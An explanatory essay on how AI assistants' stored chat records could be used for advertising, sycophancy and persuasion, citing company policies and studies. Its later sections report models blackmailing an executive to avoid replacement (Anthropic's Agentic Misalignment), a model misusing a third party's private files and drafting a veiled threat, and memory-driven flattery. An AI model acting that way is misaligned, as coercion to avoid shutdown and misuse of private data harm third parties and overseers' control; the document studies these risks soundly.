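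The companies behind the main assistants have reserved similar rights. OpenAI's privacy policy of June 2025 allowed it to disclose personal data to the other parties in a deal while they examined it, and to transfer the data to a successor along with its other assets. Anthropic's policy has a comparable clause. In its advertising principles, OpenAI promises never to sell users' data to advertisers, but that promise doesn't cover a buyer of the whole business.

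A new owner with its own records could learn more about Ana even without a better model. A retailer could compare her chats with her purchases, and a health insurer could compare her questions about palpitations with her claims. Whether the new owner may do this depends on the law and on the promises it inherits from the previous owner.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

When Ana wrote about Marta's loan in March 2025, ChatGPT had no advertisements. Hindustan Times' *Last resort to reality* reports that Sam Altman called them "a last resort" in May 2024. It also quotes OpenAI's privacy policy of 27 June 2025, in which the company said it did not process personal data for "targeted advertising", as US state privacy laws define the term. Ana's messages from the second half of 2025 date from that period.

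On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced plans to test ads in ChatGPT. Its *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) described the first ads as relevant to the user's current conversation, though it also said that people could turn personalisation off. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that by the time the American test began on 9 February, the company was matching ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their earlier interactions with ads.

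OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page, gives the most detailed account of what the system can use.

| Information | Personalised ads on | Personalised ads off |
|---|---|---|
| Current chat | Yes | Yes |
| General location and language | Yes | Yes |
| Past chats and memory | Yes, unless the user turns this off separately | No |
| Ads the user has seen, hidden or clicked, and topics linked to her | Yes | No |

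The page refers to both "recent chats" and "past chats", so it isn't clear how far back the system looks. A conversation from 2024 might matter mainly because something from it is in Ana's profile. With personalisation on, the system can also use ChatGPT's personalised replies in the current chat. If ChatGPT mentions her new flat because the move is in its memory, that reply could help select a furniture advert.

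Ads appear only on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan. OpenAI doesn't show them in temporary chats or to accounts it believes belong to people under 18. Free users can remove the ads by accepting fewer messages and losing some tools, such as image generation.

OpenAI doesn't show ads next to conversations about health, mental health or politics. But its help page doesn't rule out a past chat about health influencing which ads appear next to a different conversation. OpenAI's separate promise about health data covers connected medical records and the chats that draw on them, but Ana typed her questions about palpitations two years before she could connect any records. The published rules don't make clear whether those questions could make her more likely to see an ad for a sleep tracker while she plans a holiday.

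Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of views and clicks, but not users' chats, memories, names, email addresses or precise locations. A click can still indirectly reveal something about the user. Digiday's *ChatGPT ads land in U.K. as OpenAI outlines EU privacy rules* reports that US advertisers can enter "context hints" describing the conversations in which their product would be relevant. A letting agent who asked for conversations about moving out after a separation could reasonably guess that anyone who arrived through that advert was separating. OpenAI has promised safeguards against very narrow targeting, which should make such guesses harder.

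In the European Union, OpenAI asks for consent before it personalises ads. Digiday's *OpenAI builds offerings on consent as it expands ChatGPT ads to Europe* dates the detailed policy to 14 August 2026. With consent, the system may use past chats, memory and information from advertisers, such as what someone bought after clicking. People who refuse still get ads, based on the current chat, location, time of day and device type (Cornelißen, 2026, *ChatGPT-Werbung*). Past chats and memories play no part in these ads (Pogorelec, 2026, *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*). According to the help page, personalised ads weren't available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland at first, so the policy covered uses OpenAI had yet to introduce there.

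OpenAI also advertises its own products on other companies' sites, and people easily confuse these ads with the ones inside ChatGPT. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now tracks users for ads by default* reports that in spring 2026 the company turned on marketing cookies for free users and began sharing cookie identifiers and email addresses with advertising partners. OpenAI doesn't share conversations or uploaded files for this purpose.

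By 31 August 2026, OpenAI's ad revenue had reached a rate of $1 billion a year and its ads were available in more than 40 countries, according to its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Most campaigns used bids based on clicks or on results such as sales, which gives OpenAI a reason to predict what a user will do after seeing an ad. Ana's record was built to help answer her questions, but an advertising system would use it to estimate what she is likely to buy.

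### Meta's use of AI chats

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, connected its assistant to its existing advertising business. In October 2025 it announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the posts and ads they see on its other services. Someone who chats about hiking might then see hiking groups and ads for boots. The change did not initially apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

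Meta said it would not use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to select ads. As stated, this goes further than OpenAI's placement rule, because it stops these topics from influencing ads anywhere. But Meta gives people less choice, because they can adjust their ad preferences but can't fully exclude their chats from ad selection while still using the assistant. Meta can also combine the chats with years of activity on its social networks, which gives it a larger H for many people than a company that runs only a chatbot would have.

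### Zoë Hitzig's objection

Zoë Hitzig worked at OpenAI for two years on how the company built and priced its models and on early safety policy. She resigned the week the ad test began and explained why in a New York Times essay on 11 February 2026, which the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted.

Hitzig says people told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs partly because they thought it had no hidden agenda. She doesn't think advertising is wrong in itself, but she argues that using this archive for advertising could make it possible to manipulate people in ways "we don't have the tools to understand, let alone prevent".

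She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles, but feared that pressure to earn more would gradually weaken them. Her example is Facebook, which once promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes, but later abolished the votes. Facebook also presented some privacy changes as giving users more control, but the US Federal Trade Commission found that they had made private information public. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* adds that an expected stock market listing would increase the pressure on OpenAI to grow quickly.

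OpenAI did not respond to Scripps News' questions about the essay, according to ABC15's *AI safety shake-up*, and did not immediately respond to CNN. On the day the test began, a spokesperson had already told Axios that the aim was to support wider access "while maintaining the trust people place in ChatGPT for important and personal tasks" (*OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI also says that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and don't affect its answers, and that it doesn't optimise for the time people spend in ChatGPT. In March it reported that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few users dismissed them.

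Those figures don't rule out Hitzig's main worry, because someone who doesn't notice that an ad exploits her fears will keep trusting the assistant. But Hitzig had little direct evidence for it. She relied on reports that OpenAI was already trying to increase daily use, probably by making the model more flattering, and gave no example of an ad that had manipulated anyone.

OpenAI's actions since then fit both accounts. In January it planned to show ads to logged-in adults, below answers, based on the current conversation. It has since begun basing ads on past chats too, tested ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image, and set rules for ads shown to people who aren't logged in. It has kept its promises about independent answers, sensitive topics and advertisers' access to chats, at least in its published rules.

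Hitzig proposed three alternatives. Business customers could pay a surcharge that funds free access for everyone else. OpenAI could keep the ads but give a board that includes user representatives binding authority over which conversations the company may use for them. Or an independent trust or cooperative could control people's data, as the Swiss cooperative MIDATA does with health records.

The trust would do most to limit inheritance, because a company can't sell or repurpose records that it doesn't control. It would also be the hardest to run. MIDATA's members decide case by case whether researchers may see their data, while an assistant needs parts of Ana's record whenever she asks a question that depends on it. A trust could give the assistant standing access to answer her questions and require a separate decision for anything else. It would then have to decide whether answering her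 with a much more capable model still counts as the same use.

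## Whether knowing a person makes an AI more agreeable and more persuasive

Suppose Ana leaves Marta out of their father's birthday dinner and then asks ChatGPT whether she was wrong. Its notes contain mostly her side of the quarrel, so it might excuse her more readily than an assistant with no notes on either sister. That would be sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The same notes might also help it persuade Ana to phone Marta and apologise. That could do the family good, but an advertiser or a political campaign could use the same skill.

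In experiments so far, memory made most of the tested models more agreeable, and some of them much more so. Personal information added little to an AI's persuasiveness, though the persuaders never had anything like Ana's record.

### Advice from models that had read two weeks of chats

In April 2026 CJR described a study that used 38 people's real conversations to compare models with and without memory. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had students at American colleges replace their usual chatbot with a study chatbot for two weeks. The study chatbot ran on GPT 4.1 Mini and kept everything in one continuous conversation. The students sent an average of 90 messages each, or about 34,000 tokens including the replies.

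The researchers then took ten stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They chose ones where readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong, and rewrote them so that any student might have asked the question. Five models answered each one, sometimes with no background, sometimes after reading a student's chats, and sometimes with a memory profile that a model had distilled from those chats. GPT-4o judged the answers, counting one as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the person had done something wrong.

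| Model | Sycophantic answers with no background | Change with the student's chats | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

Gemini was the least agreeable model without background, but it excused the user about three-quarters of the time when it had a profile. GPT 5.1 didn't change significantly in either condition, so memory doesn't have to make a model more agreeable.

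It isn't clear that the models agreed more because they knew the students. Some also became more agreeable after reading machine-written conversations about facts and writing tasks, which contained nothing about any student. Those conversations raised Llama's rate by 15 points, Gemini's by 9 and GPT 4.1 Mini's by 5. For Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini, the students also rated how well the model had understood their personality, and better understanding didn't lead to significantly more agreement. The profiles also came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user. If so, a provider could reduce the problem by rewriting a few lines of instructions, without deleting anything about Ana.

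The judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time, so small differences in the table mean little. Llama's results are even less reliable, because it answered with gibberish after reading some of the chats, and the researchers had to exclude 38% of them.

They also tested whether models tailor political explanations to the reader. Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini each described a policy the US government could adopt on subjects such as healthcare or immigration, with and without the student's chats. The students rated from 1 to 4 how closely each explanation matched their own views. On average, the chats made no significant difference. But when a model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, its explanations scored between a quarter and half a point higher than when it could not infer them at all. In the advice test, what the model had inferred about the person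 made no such difference.

Some of this mirroring is deliberate. CJR quotes Sam Altman as saying that if a user wants OpenAI's product to be conservative, "it should reflect you". Many users would be happy with that, but someone who asks for a neutral account of a tax proposal may not realise that the assistant has slanted its answer towards her views.

### What a short note leaves out

In the advice test, three of the five models agreed with the user more when given a condensed profile than when given the chats it came from. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason. They used 598 questions about science, medicine and everyday morality that had accepted answers. For each question, they had two language models play out a conversation between a user with a mistaken belief and an assistant. A model then answered the original question, given either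 the whole conversation or only a memory system's notes on it. They tested three memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep, which are products that developers can add to their own assistants.

The main measure is how often a model switches to the user's wrong answer on questions it answers correctly when it knows nothing about the user. These are the results for GPT-5.2.

| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
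|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| The whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The first row is above zero because a model can answer the same question differently on another try. Other models showed the same pattern. With Mem0, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 1.6% to 40.2% on the moral questions, and Kimi K2.5, an open model, reached 69.8%.

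Suppose Ana tells an assistant that it is acceptable to read her husband's email because they are still married, and the assistant objects. Mem0 kept an average of 1.3 notes from each moral conversation, about 35 words in total. A note that short might record only that Ana thinks spouses may read each other's email. When she later asks whether to open his inbox, the model would have her opinion but not the objection, and could easily treat that opinion as a standard she wants it to apply.

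Further tests support this explanation. When the assistant in the original conversation pushed back instead of supporting the user, Mem0's rate on moral questions barely fell, from 43.7% to 42.1%. Zep's fell from 24.8% to 15.7%, probably because its notes keep some of what the assistant said. When the user admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate dropped to 6.9%. Notes from Mem0 or MemOS also helped when the user had been right and the model wrong, moving the model to the right answer on about 87% of the moral questions, though with a wide margin of error. The models seem to follow the notes whether or not the notes are true.

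Labelling text as a memory also has its own effect. Bensal and colleagues gave a model the full conversation and measured how often it adopted the user's wrong moral view. It did so 12.6% of the time with a minimal instruction and 21.4% of the time with the instruction normally used for memories. This fits the suspicion that the instruction to personalise caused part of the increase in the students' experiment.

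The researchers tried three remedies with Mem0, which had a rate of 41.0% on moral questions in this round. A warning that memories may contain opinions or misconceptions lowered the rate to 26.5%. Having Mem0 take notes on the assistant's replies as well as the user's messages lowered it to 20.3%, and replacing the notes with a prose summary of both sides of the conversation lowered it to 12.8%. The last two remedies also slightly improved the model's score on a separate test of factual recall, while the warning slightly reduced it.

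None of the remedies is ready for use. When Mem0 took notes on both speakers, it tended to record the assistant's correction as something the user believed. The summaries had no way to revise old claims, so they would probably become contradictory over several years. OpenAI's rebuilt memory writes and revises prose, which might help, but these researchers didn't test it. They also wrote their conversations to contain a mistake about the question that came next, so the rates don't show how often this happens to ordinary users.

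### Keeping memories out of answers

In a third set of tests, *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models short lists of invented memories and then asked questions that called for an objective answer. The median model failed on 97% of these questions by deferring to the user's stored beliefs or self-image.

That figure comes from a test designed to make models fail, so it doesn't measure how often people receive bad advice in everyday use and is more useful for comparing models. The researchers used a search program that kept varying the memories and questions until models reliably failed. They also asked each question three times and counted a single bad answer as a failure. Turning the memories off reduced the failures substantially, so memory was a large part of the cause.

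GPT-5.2 did best, failing on 59% of the questions, and Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 87.5%. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 failed on all of them, even though they were among the best at using memories when these were relevant. In the two model families the researchers compared by size, larger models were no less sycophantic. A successor that uses Ana's notes better won't necessarily be better at ignoring them when they're irrelevant.

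Pulipaka and colleagues also checked whether models used memories where they didn't belong, such as letting a person's school experiences influence an answer about her health. The median failure rate was 53%, but it ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for one version of Qwen3, an open model.

Filtering the memories before the model sees them can prevent both problems, but it can also remove memories the model needs. One filter let through only memories whose meaning was close enough to the question. At its strictest setting, memories stopped turning up in the wrong place and sycophantic failures fell from 88% to 14%, but the models failed on 97% of the questions that needed a memory, up from 20%. A gentler filter, in which another model chose the relevant memories, left sycophancy nearly unchanged. The quarrel with Marta, for example, is relevant to a question about the birthday dinner, so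 such a filter would let it through, and the model would still have to use it without adopting Ana's view of it.

*PersistBench* also includes a more promising approach, a set of instructions that a program improved by analyzing the models' mistakes. The instructions told the model to judge each memory's relevance and never to treat the user's opinions as facts. They balanced safety and usefulness better than telling the model to ignore memories by default. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) makes similar distinctions, testing whether an assistant chooses correctly between ignoring a memory, limiting its influence, updating it and using it.

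Agreement can influence people too. Jain and colleagues cite a man who became convinced, over 300 hours of conversation with ChatGPT, that he had discovered a new mathematical formula. CJR reports on a paper in *Science* whose participants rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use those models again, which gives companies a reason not to reduce sycophancy. But an assistant that agrees with Ana can only push her further toward what she already believes, so changing her mind would take something other than agreement.

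### GPT-4 with six facts about its opponent

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment that did most to raise concern about personalised persuasion. Between December 2023 and February 2024, 820 people in the United States debated either another person or GPT-4 for ten minutes. The topics ranged from whether the penny should stay in circulation to whether colleges should consider race in admissions. The researchers assigned each person a side at random, so many people argued for something they didn't believe.

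In some debates, one side also had six facts about its opponent: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. GPT-4 was instructed to use them to tailor its arguments. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and immediately after the debate.

People who debated GPT-4 when it had these facts had 81.7% higher odds of ending up in closer agreement with their opponent than people who debated a human who didn't have them. Most readers would overestimate the difference from that figure. If half the people who debated a human reached a certain level of agreement, about 64.5% of those who debated the informed GPT-4 would reach it. When GPT-4 didn't have the facts, the odds were 21.3% higher than with a human, a difference small enough to be chance. Having the facts didn't make human debaters detectably more persuasive.

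The headline result compares an informed AI with an uninformed human, so it combines the effect of having the facts with the difference between AI and human debaters. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the facts isolates their effect. Dividing the two results (1.817 by 1.213) gives about 50% higher odds with the facts, which would be a large effect. But each of these groups had only 150 debates, and even the advantage over humans when GPT-4 had the facts could plausibly have been anything from 26% to 161%. The fact that only one of the two results is statistically significant doesn't show that they differ. These figures come from the working paper; *Nature Human Behaviour* published a later version in 2025.

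### A much larger test that found little benefit

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) directly compared AI persuaders with and without personal information, on a far larger scale. The work came largely from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, and from several universities, and was later published in *Science*. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

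The personal information was in some ways richer than six demographic facts. The models received the person's starting opinion and written reasons for it. Some versions were also trained on conversations labelled with nine further details, such as age, gender and political party. In others, a second model used all this information to predict which of several draft replies would change the person's mind most, and the persuading model sent that reply.

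Personal information added 0.43 points to the change in opinion, and no method of using it added more than 1 point. The effect is probably real, because the sample was large enough to rule out an effect of zero, but other changes had much larger effects.

| Change to the persuader | Extra change in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Personal information about the listener | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
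| An instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Sending the most promising of at least 12 drafts (open models) | 2.32 |
| A later version of GPT-4o instead of an earlier one | 3.50 |

A model instructed only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points, and personal information increased this effect by about a twentieth. The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size and differed mainly in post-training, the further training that shapes how a model responds. Choosing among drafts added about 0.6 points for commercial models, much less than for open ones.

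Most of the successful methods seem to have worked by packing in information. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Methods based on psychology did worse. Two of them, appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out their experiences through sympathetic questions, were less persuasive than the basic instruction. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

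A month after a nine-minute chat with GPT-4o, people still showed between 36% and 42% of the original change in their views. These figures are for AI persuasion in general, not for the small extra effect of personal information.

### Beating expert persuaders without a profile

Several members of the same team then tested whether AI could persuade better than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in four experiments by AISI, Oxford and others. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to prepare, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

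AI still changed opinions the most, moving them about 13 points out of 100 more than a neutral chat did, compared with 8.3 for the debaters and 6.9 for the fundraisers. In a separate test, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking with a fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

Personal data apparently played no part in this, beyond what people told the models during the conversation. The researchers instructed the models to provide information, and their account of the experiments doesn't mention giving the models any facts about the listener.

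The amount the AI wrote mattered most to its persuasiveness. It wrote about 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the human debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and was only as persuasive as debaters who had practised against it. Human persuaders who relied on stories, their partner's values or open questions did no better than those who relied on facts.

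The effects had largely faded by September 2026, between five and ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. People who had talked about donating received another £1 about four and a half months later, and the earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

### Why the persuasion results differ

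The 2024 and 2025 experiments conflict partly because they made different comparisons. Salvi and colleagues mainly compared humans with an AI that had personal information, while the 2025 experiments compared AI with AI. Models are often more persuasive than people even without personal information, so the 81.7% figure includes an advantage that doesn't come from that information. The larger 2025 experiments are better evidence of how much the information itself adds, at least in a short political conversation.

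Effects may also be weak because the AI knows too little about the person. Knowing that Ana is a 41-year-old woman who works in construction doesn't help much in predicting which argument would persuade her. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an earlier test in which political messages that GPT-4 tailored to up to nine personal attributes were, on average, no more persuasive than a good generic message. It also describes conversations in which GPT-4 addressed the particular conspiracy theory a person believed and the reasons they gave for it. Belief in the theories fell by about 21% and stayed lower for at least two months.

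That contrast is suggestive, but the fall in belief doesn't show how much the tailoring contributed, since a good general rebuttal might have worked too. The 2025 experiments also gave models people's own reasons, and this barely helped. Perhaps the models learned most of what they needed from the conversation itself. Someone who disagrees with a policy usually explains why within a message or two, and then even an AI with no notes can respond to the objection.

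The subject of the conversation probably matters more. On a question such as immigration or tax, the same facts can sway many people, and a model can produce dozens of them without knowing whom it is talking to. If Ana is deciding whether to lend Marta money again, general facts about family loans are of limited use. Ana's records contain the persuasive facts, such as how much Marta still owes, what Marta wrote in her email and what Ana can afford after the separation. So even if AI persuades mainly by supplying information, a personal record could make it much more persuasive about personal decisions, though none of these experiments tested that.

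*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that findings conflict across studies because experimenters use personal information in such different ways, from demographic facts to people's initial preferences. It also points out that people use chatbots mostly for writing, learning and looking things up, and that researchers have hardly studied whether tailoring an answer to someone's situation makes them rely on it more in these uses.

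These tests also differ from Ana's case in time and trust. Participants talked with a stranger, usually for nine to fourteen minutes. Ana has used the same assistant for years, and it could return to a subject whenever she does. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it, and Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the questions for future research. They also suggest that people may find a persuader they know and trust harder to resist. They were writing about friends and doctors, but the point could apply to a familiar assistant too.

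### Predicting which argument will change someone's mind

An assistant with a long record of its user could draft several arguments and pick the one most likely to persuade them. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to predict which arguments will persuade a particular person. The data came from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and mark the comments that change their mind. The system used what a person had previously written on Reddit to predict which comments they would mark.

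The system uses three models. The first reads the new post and writes a search query for information the post leaves out. For a post on healthcare policy, it might look for evidence of whether the writer puts personal freedom above the common good. The second turns the retrieved posts into a short profile suited to the argument. The third uses the profile to predict whether a comment will succeed. The researchers trained the first two models by rewarding queries and profiles that led to better predictions, so nobody had to decide in advance which facts about a person matter.

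They scored the predictions with F1, the same 0-to-1 measure as in the tests of inferred traits.

| What the predictor knew about the person | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Retrieved posts, unedited | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Demographic facts drawn from retrieved posts | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Profile trained for this task | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

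The trained profile was better than the raw posts for all three models. Other kinds of profile, including general summaries of a person's history, could be worse than no profile. An ordinary assistant profile isn't written to predict what will persuade someone, so it might be of little use for that even if it is entirely accurate.

The predictions were still far from reliable. The larger Llama model ranked a successful comment above an unsuccessful one 68% of the time, up from 65%. GPT-4o mini fell from 64% to 63% on this measure, so its higher F1 doesn't mean it got better at telling successful comments from unsuccessful ones.

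The three models' lists of the five most useful old posts also had little more than one post in common on average. A profile tuned for one model might therefore work poorly for its successor, but a successor with access to the original posts could make its own selection.

Park and colleagues predict persuasion but don't measure it. Their system worked on discussions that had already ended, and it never wrote an argument or tested one on anyone. The forum's users were also unusual because they had asked to hear opposing views.

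Part of the 2025 experiments came closest to testing such predictions in live conversation. A model with personal information chose among drafts, which added less than a point. That model had a few facts and a short statement from each person, whereas Park and colleagues could draw on an average of 784 old posts and comments for each new post. A better predictor might achieve more, but their results don't show that it would.

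### No persuasion test with months of real chats

The main gap in the evidence about someone like Ana is that none of these experiments gave a persuader months of a person's real conversations. The longest record of real chats covers two weeks, and Jain and colleagues used it to see how models would answer other people's dilemmas and explain policies. They didn't check whether the answers changed what the students thought or did. The persuasion experiments measured changes in people but gave the models at most a handful of facts and a short statement.

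In a suitable experiment, researchers would recruit people with long chat histories. The same model would discuss a real decision with each person, using the full history for some, only the profile for others, and neither for the rest. Weeks later, the researchers would check what people had decided and whether they were glad of it. Outsiders would find this experiment hard to run because companies don't offer their assistants' memory features through the interfaces that researchers normally use. A provider already has the histories and the memory system, and could run it with its users' consent.

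## What a more capable successor could do with the records

From its first conversation with Ana in 2028, a successor model may have access to records of Marta's loan, the palpitations and the messages she never sent to her husband. To influence Ana, it would also need an aim, a channel through which to reach her, and the skill to use the records to change what she thinks or does.

Ana's assistant already has access to her record, which it reads to answer her, and a channel to her, because she talks to it almost every day. If she lets it send email, it can also reach the people around her. Models have shown plenty of skill in short political conversations, though nobody has tested them with years of someone's chats. Whether a successor would help or harm Ana therefore depends heavily on its aim.

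### Who supplies the aim

A user can give the model a reason to influence someone. Ana might want her assistant to influence her, by talking her out of checking her pulse at night. But users can also direct a model at someone else. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which a user asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to search an ex-wife's old files, still on a laptop, for anything useful in a settlement. The model identified the ethical problem, then compiled a summary of her finances and medical debts that hid where the information came from. In another simulation, a user wanted a fellow board member's vote. Gemini found a confidential personnel note about him and drafted a veiled threat, pointing out that nobody else would recognise it as one.

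These cases show that a model may use private records against a third person simply because its user asks, but not how often this happens, because the researchers were looking for such failures. A model's willingness to help with a harmful request is also separate from its skill at the task. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures whether models try to persuade people of harmful things. When asked to persuade someone to join ISIS, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote empathetic and coercive arguments.

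A provider's aims are usually commercial, such as selling advertising or keeping subscribers. A provider can also give a model an aim by accident. For example, a model trained on users' ratings may learn to please people even when they would be better off hearing something unwelcome.

Someone who seized the system, such as a hacker or a thief with Ana's password, would use it for their own aims. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) reviews misuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Attackers mostly used models to gather information, develop malware and write deceptive messages, and presumed state groups also ran covert influence campaigns. So far the models have mainly sped up familiar methods. A stolen memory store would save such groups much of the work of gathering information.

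The model itself might also pursue an aim that nobody gave it, or pursue a legitimate one by means that nobody intended.

### Choosing an argument to fit Ana's beliefs

Suppose a system is trying to get Ana to lend Marta money again. Her chats suggest that she cares about fairness, since she resented losing the promotion and being ignored over the first loan. The system could try to persuade her without saying anything false. It could present a second loan as a fresh start with written terms, which might appeal to her more than a plea for generosity. It could also show her only the months in which her budget looked healthy, and never mention that Marta still owes her money.

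The same knowledge can improve advice. An assistant that remembers the first loan could point out that the sisters never agreed on whether it was a gift, and suggest that they settle the question in writing this time. If Ana has to weigh a medical risk, it could compare the odds to those of delays in a building schedule, which she deals with every week.

These uses can be hard to tell apart. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of AI persuasion, notes that there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion, for instance when someone selects facts to support a case. A rough check is whether the approach would still work if Ana knew why the assistant had chosen it. The comparison with building schedules would still work, but hiding the unpaid loan would fail once she knew the reason.

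A successor could also choose badly, even with the records. In tests so far, personal information has done little to make models more persuasive, and an interview didn't help them predict people's decisions.

### Weak moments and growing reliance

A dated record shows when someone is easiest to influence, such as the nights when Ana can't sleep and asks about her heart. Someone selling private heart scans could wait for one of those nights and wouldn't need a clever argument. Nor would someone who pressured her by threatening to forward the unsent messages to her husband.

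Dependence takes longer to develop. An assistant designed to keep Ana talking could remind her how well it understood her during the separation, and gently agree whenever she decides not to call a friend. Ireri describes a lawsuit over the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old ChatGPT user. The complaint alleges that the memory feature stored information about his personality, values and beliefs in a psychological profile that kept him engaged. Ireri cautions that it is difficult to draw a definitive causal link between memory and harm.

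By noticing the same patterns, an assistant could help earlier. If Ana's palpitations tend to follow bad weeks at work, it could suggest that she tell her doctor, who sees her twice a year and has no record of her nights. When she drafts an angry message at 2 a.m., it could suggest waiting until morning. In a crisis, a model with records showing that this is the third such night in a week, and that Ana trusts a particular friend, could help her better than a model without them. The assistant would have to avoid treating every late-night question as an emergency, or she might stop telling it things.

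### Reaching Ana through people she trusts

Ana may ignore an assistant's advice about Marta but listen to her father. An agent with access to email could write to him, or suggest to one of Ana's friends that now would be a good time to call. It could also impersonate Marta. People often recognise each other online by details that only they share, so a message mentioning the January loan and the birthday dinner would seem to come from her. With Marta's old emails, the agent could also copy her style.

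Many users' records together reveal more than any one user's. If Marta uses the same assistant as Ana, the provider or someone who stole the database could combine her side of the quarrel with Ana's. A third relative's chats might show that the father usually makes peace between them. Doing this for millions of users would produce a map of who knows, trusts and resents whom. It would include many people without accounts, because users' profiles often mention others. The audits don't show that any provider has built such a map, but they weren't designed to detect one.

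Knowledge of relationships can also protect people. If "Marta" asks Ana to send money to a new bank account, an assistant with a record of the real Marta's usual address and writing style could warn Ana to phone her first. A provider that compared messages across many users could spot a fraudster telling thousands of people the same story. Ana would probably welcome the warning, but it depends on the same access that an impersonator would want.

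### Models that found an affair in company email

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested what models do when they find compromising facts about someone who stands in their way. In the first demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 managed the email of a fictional company, Summit Bridge, with instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness. It handled routine messages sensibly and deflected a security threat. Then it learned that an executive, Kyle Johnson, would replace it that afternoon with a system that had different priorities.

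In another thread of just two messages, a woman told Kyle she had found his tie under her bed, and he angrily told her never to write to his work address about such things. The model concluded that he was having an affair and that this gave it leverage. It sent him an email hinting at what it knew and urging him to talk before the replacement went ahead.

Two short emails were enough, so a model doesn't need years of records to find leverage, although a larger store is more likely to contain some. The model could also read Kyle's messages even though he wasn't asking it for anything, and Marta is in the same position once Ana connects her inbox.

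Anthropic then ran a text version of the scenario 100 times with each of 16 models. In one variant, the model faced replacement and had been given a goal that conflicted with the company's new direction. In another, it faced replacement but had not been given a goal, and the emails said its successor would have the same priorities. The table shows how often some of the models used blackmail.

| Model | Replacement and conflicting goals | Replacement only |
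|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4.1 stopped blackmailing once it had no instructed goal, so its blackmail seems to have depended on the goal the company had given it. Claude Opus 4's behavior changed much less. In a control version with neither a threat nor a conflict, no model blackmailed Kyle, even though the compromising information was still there.

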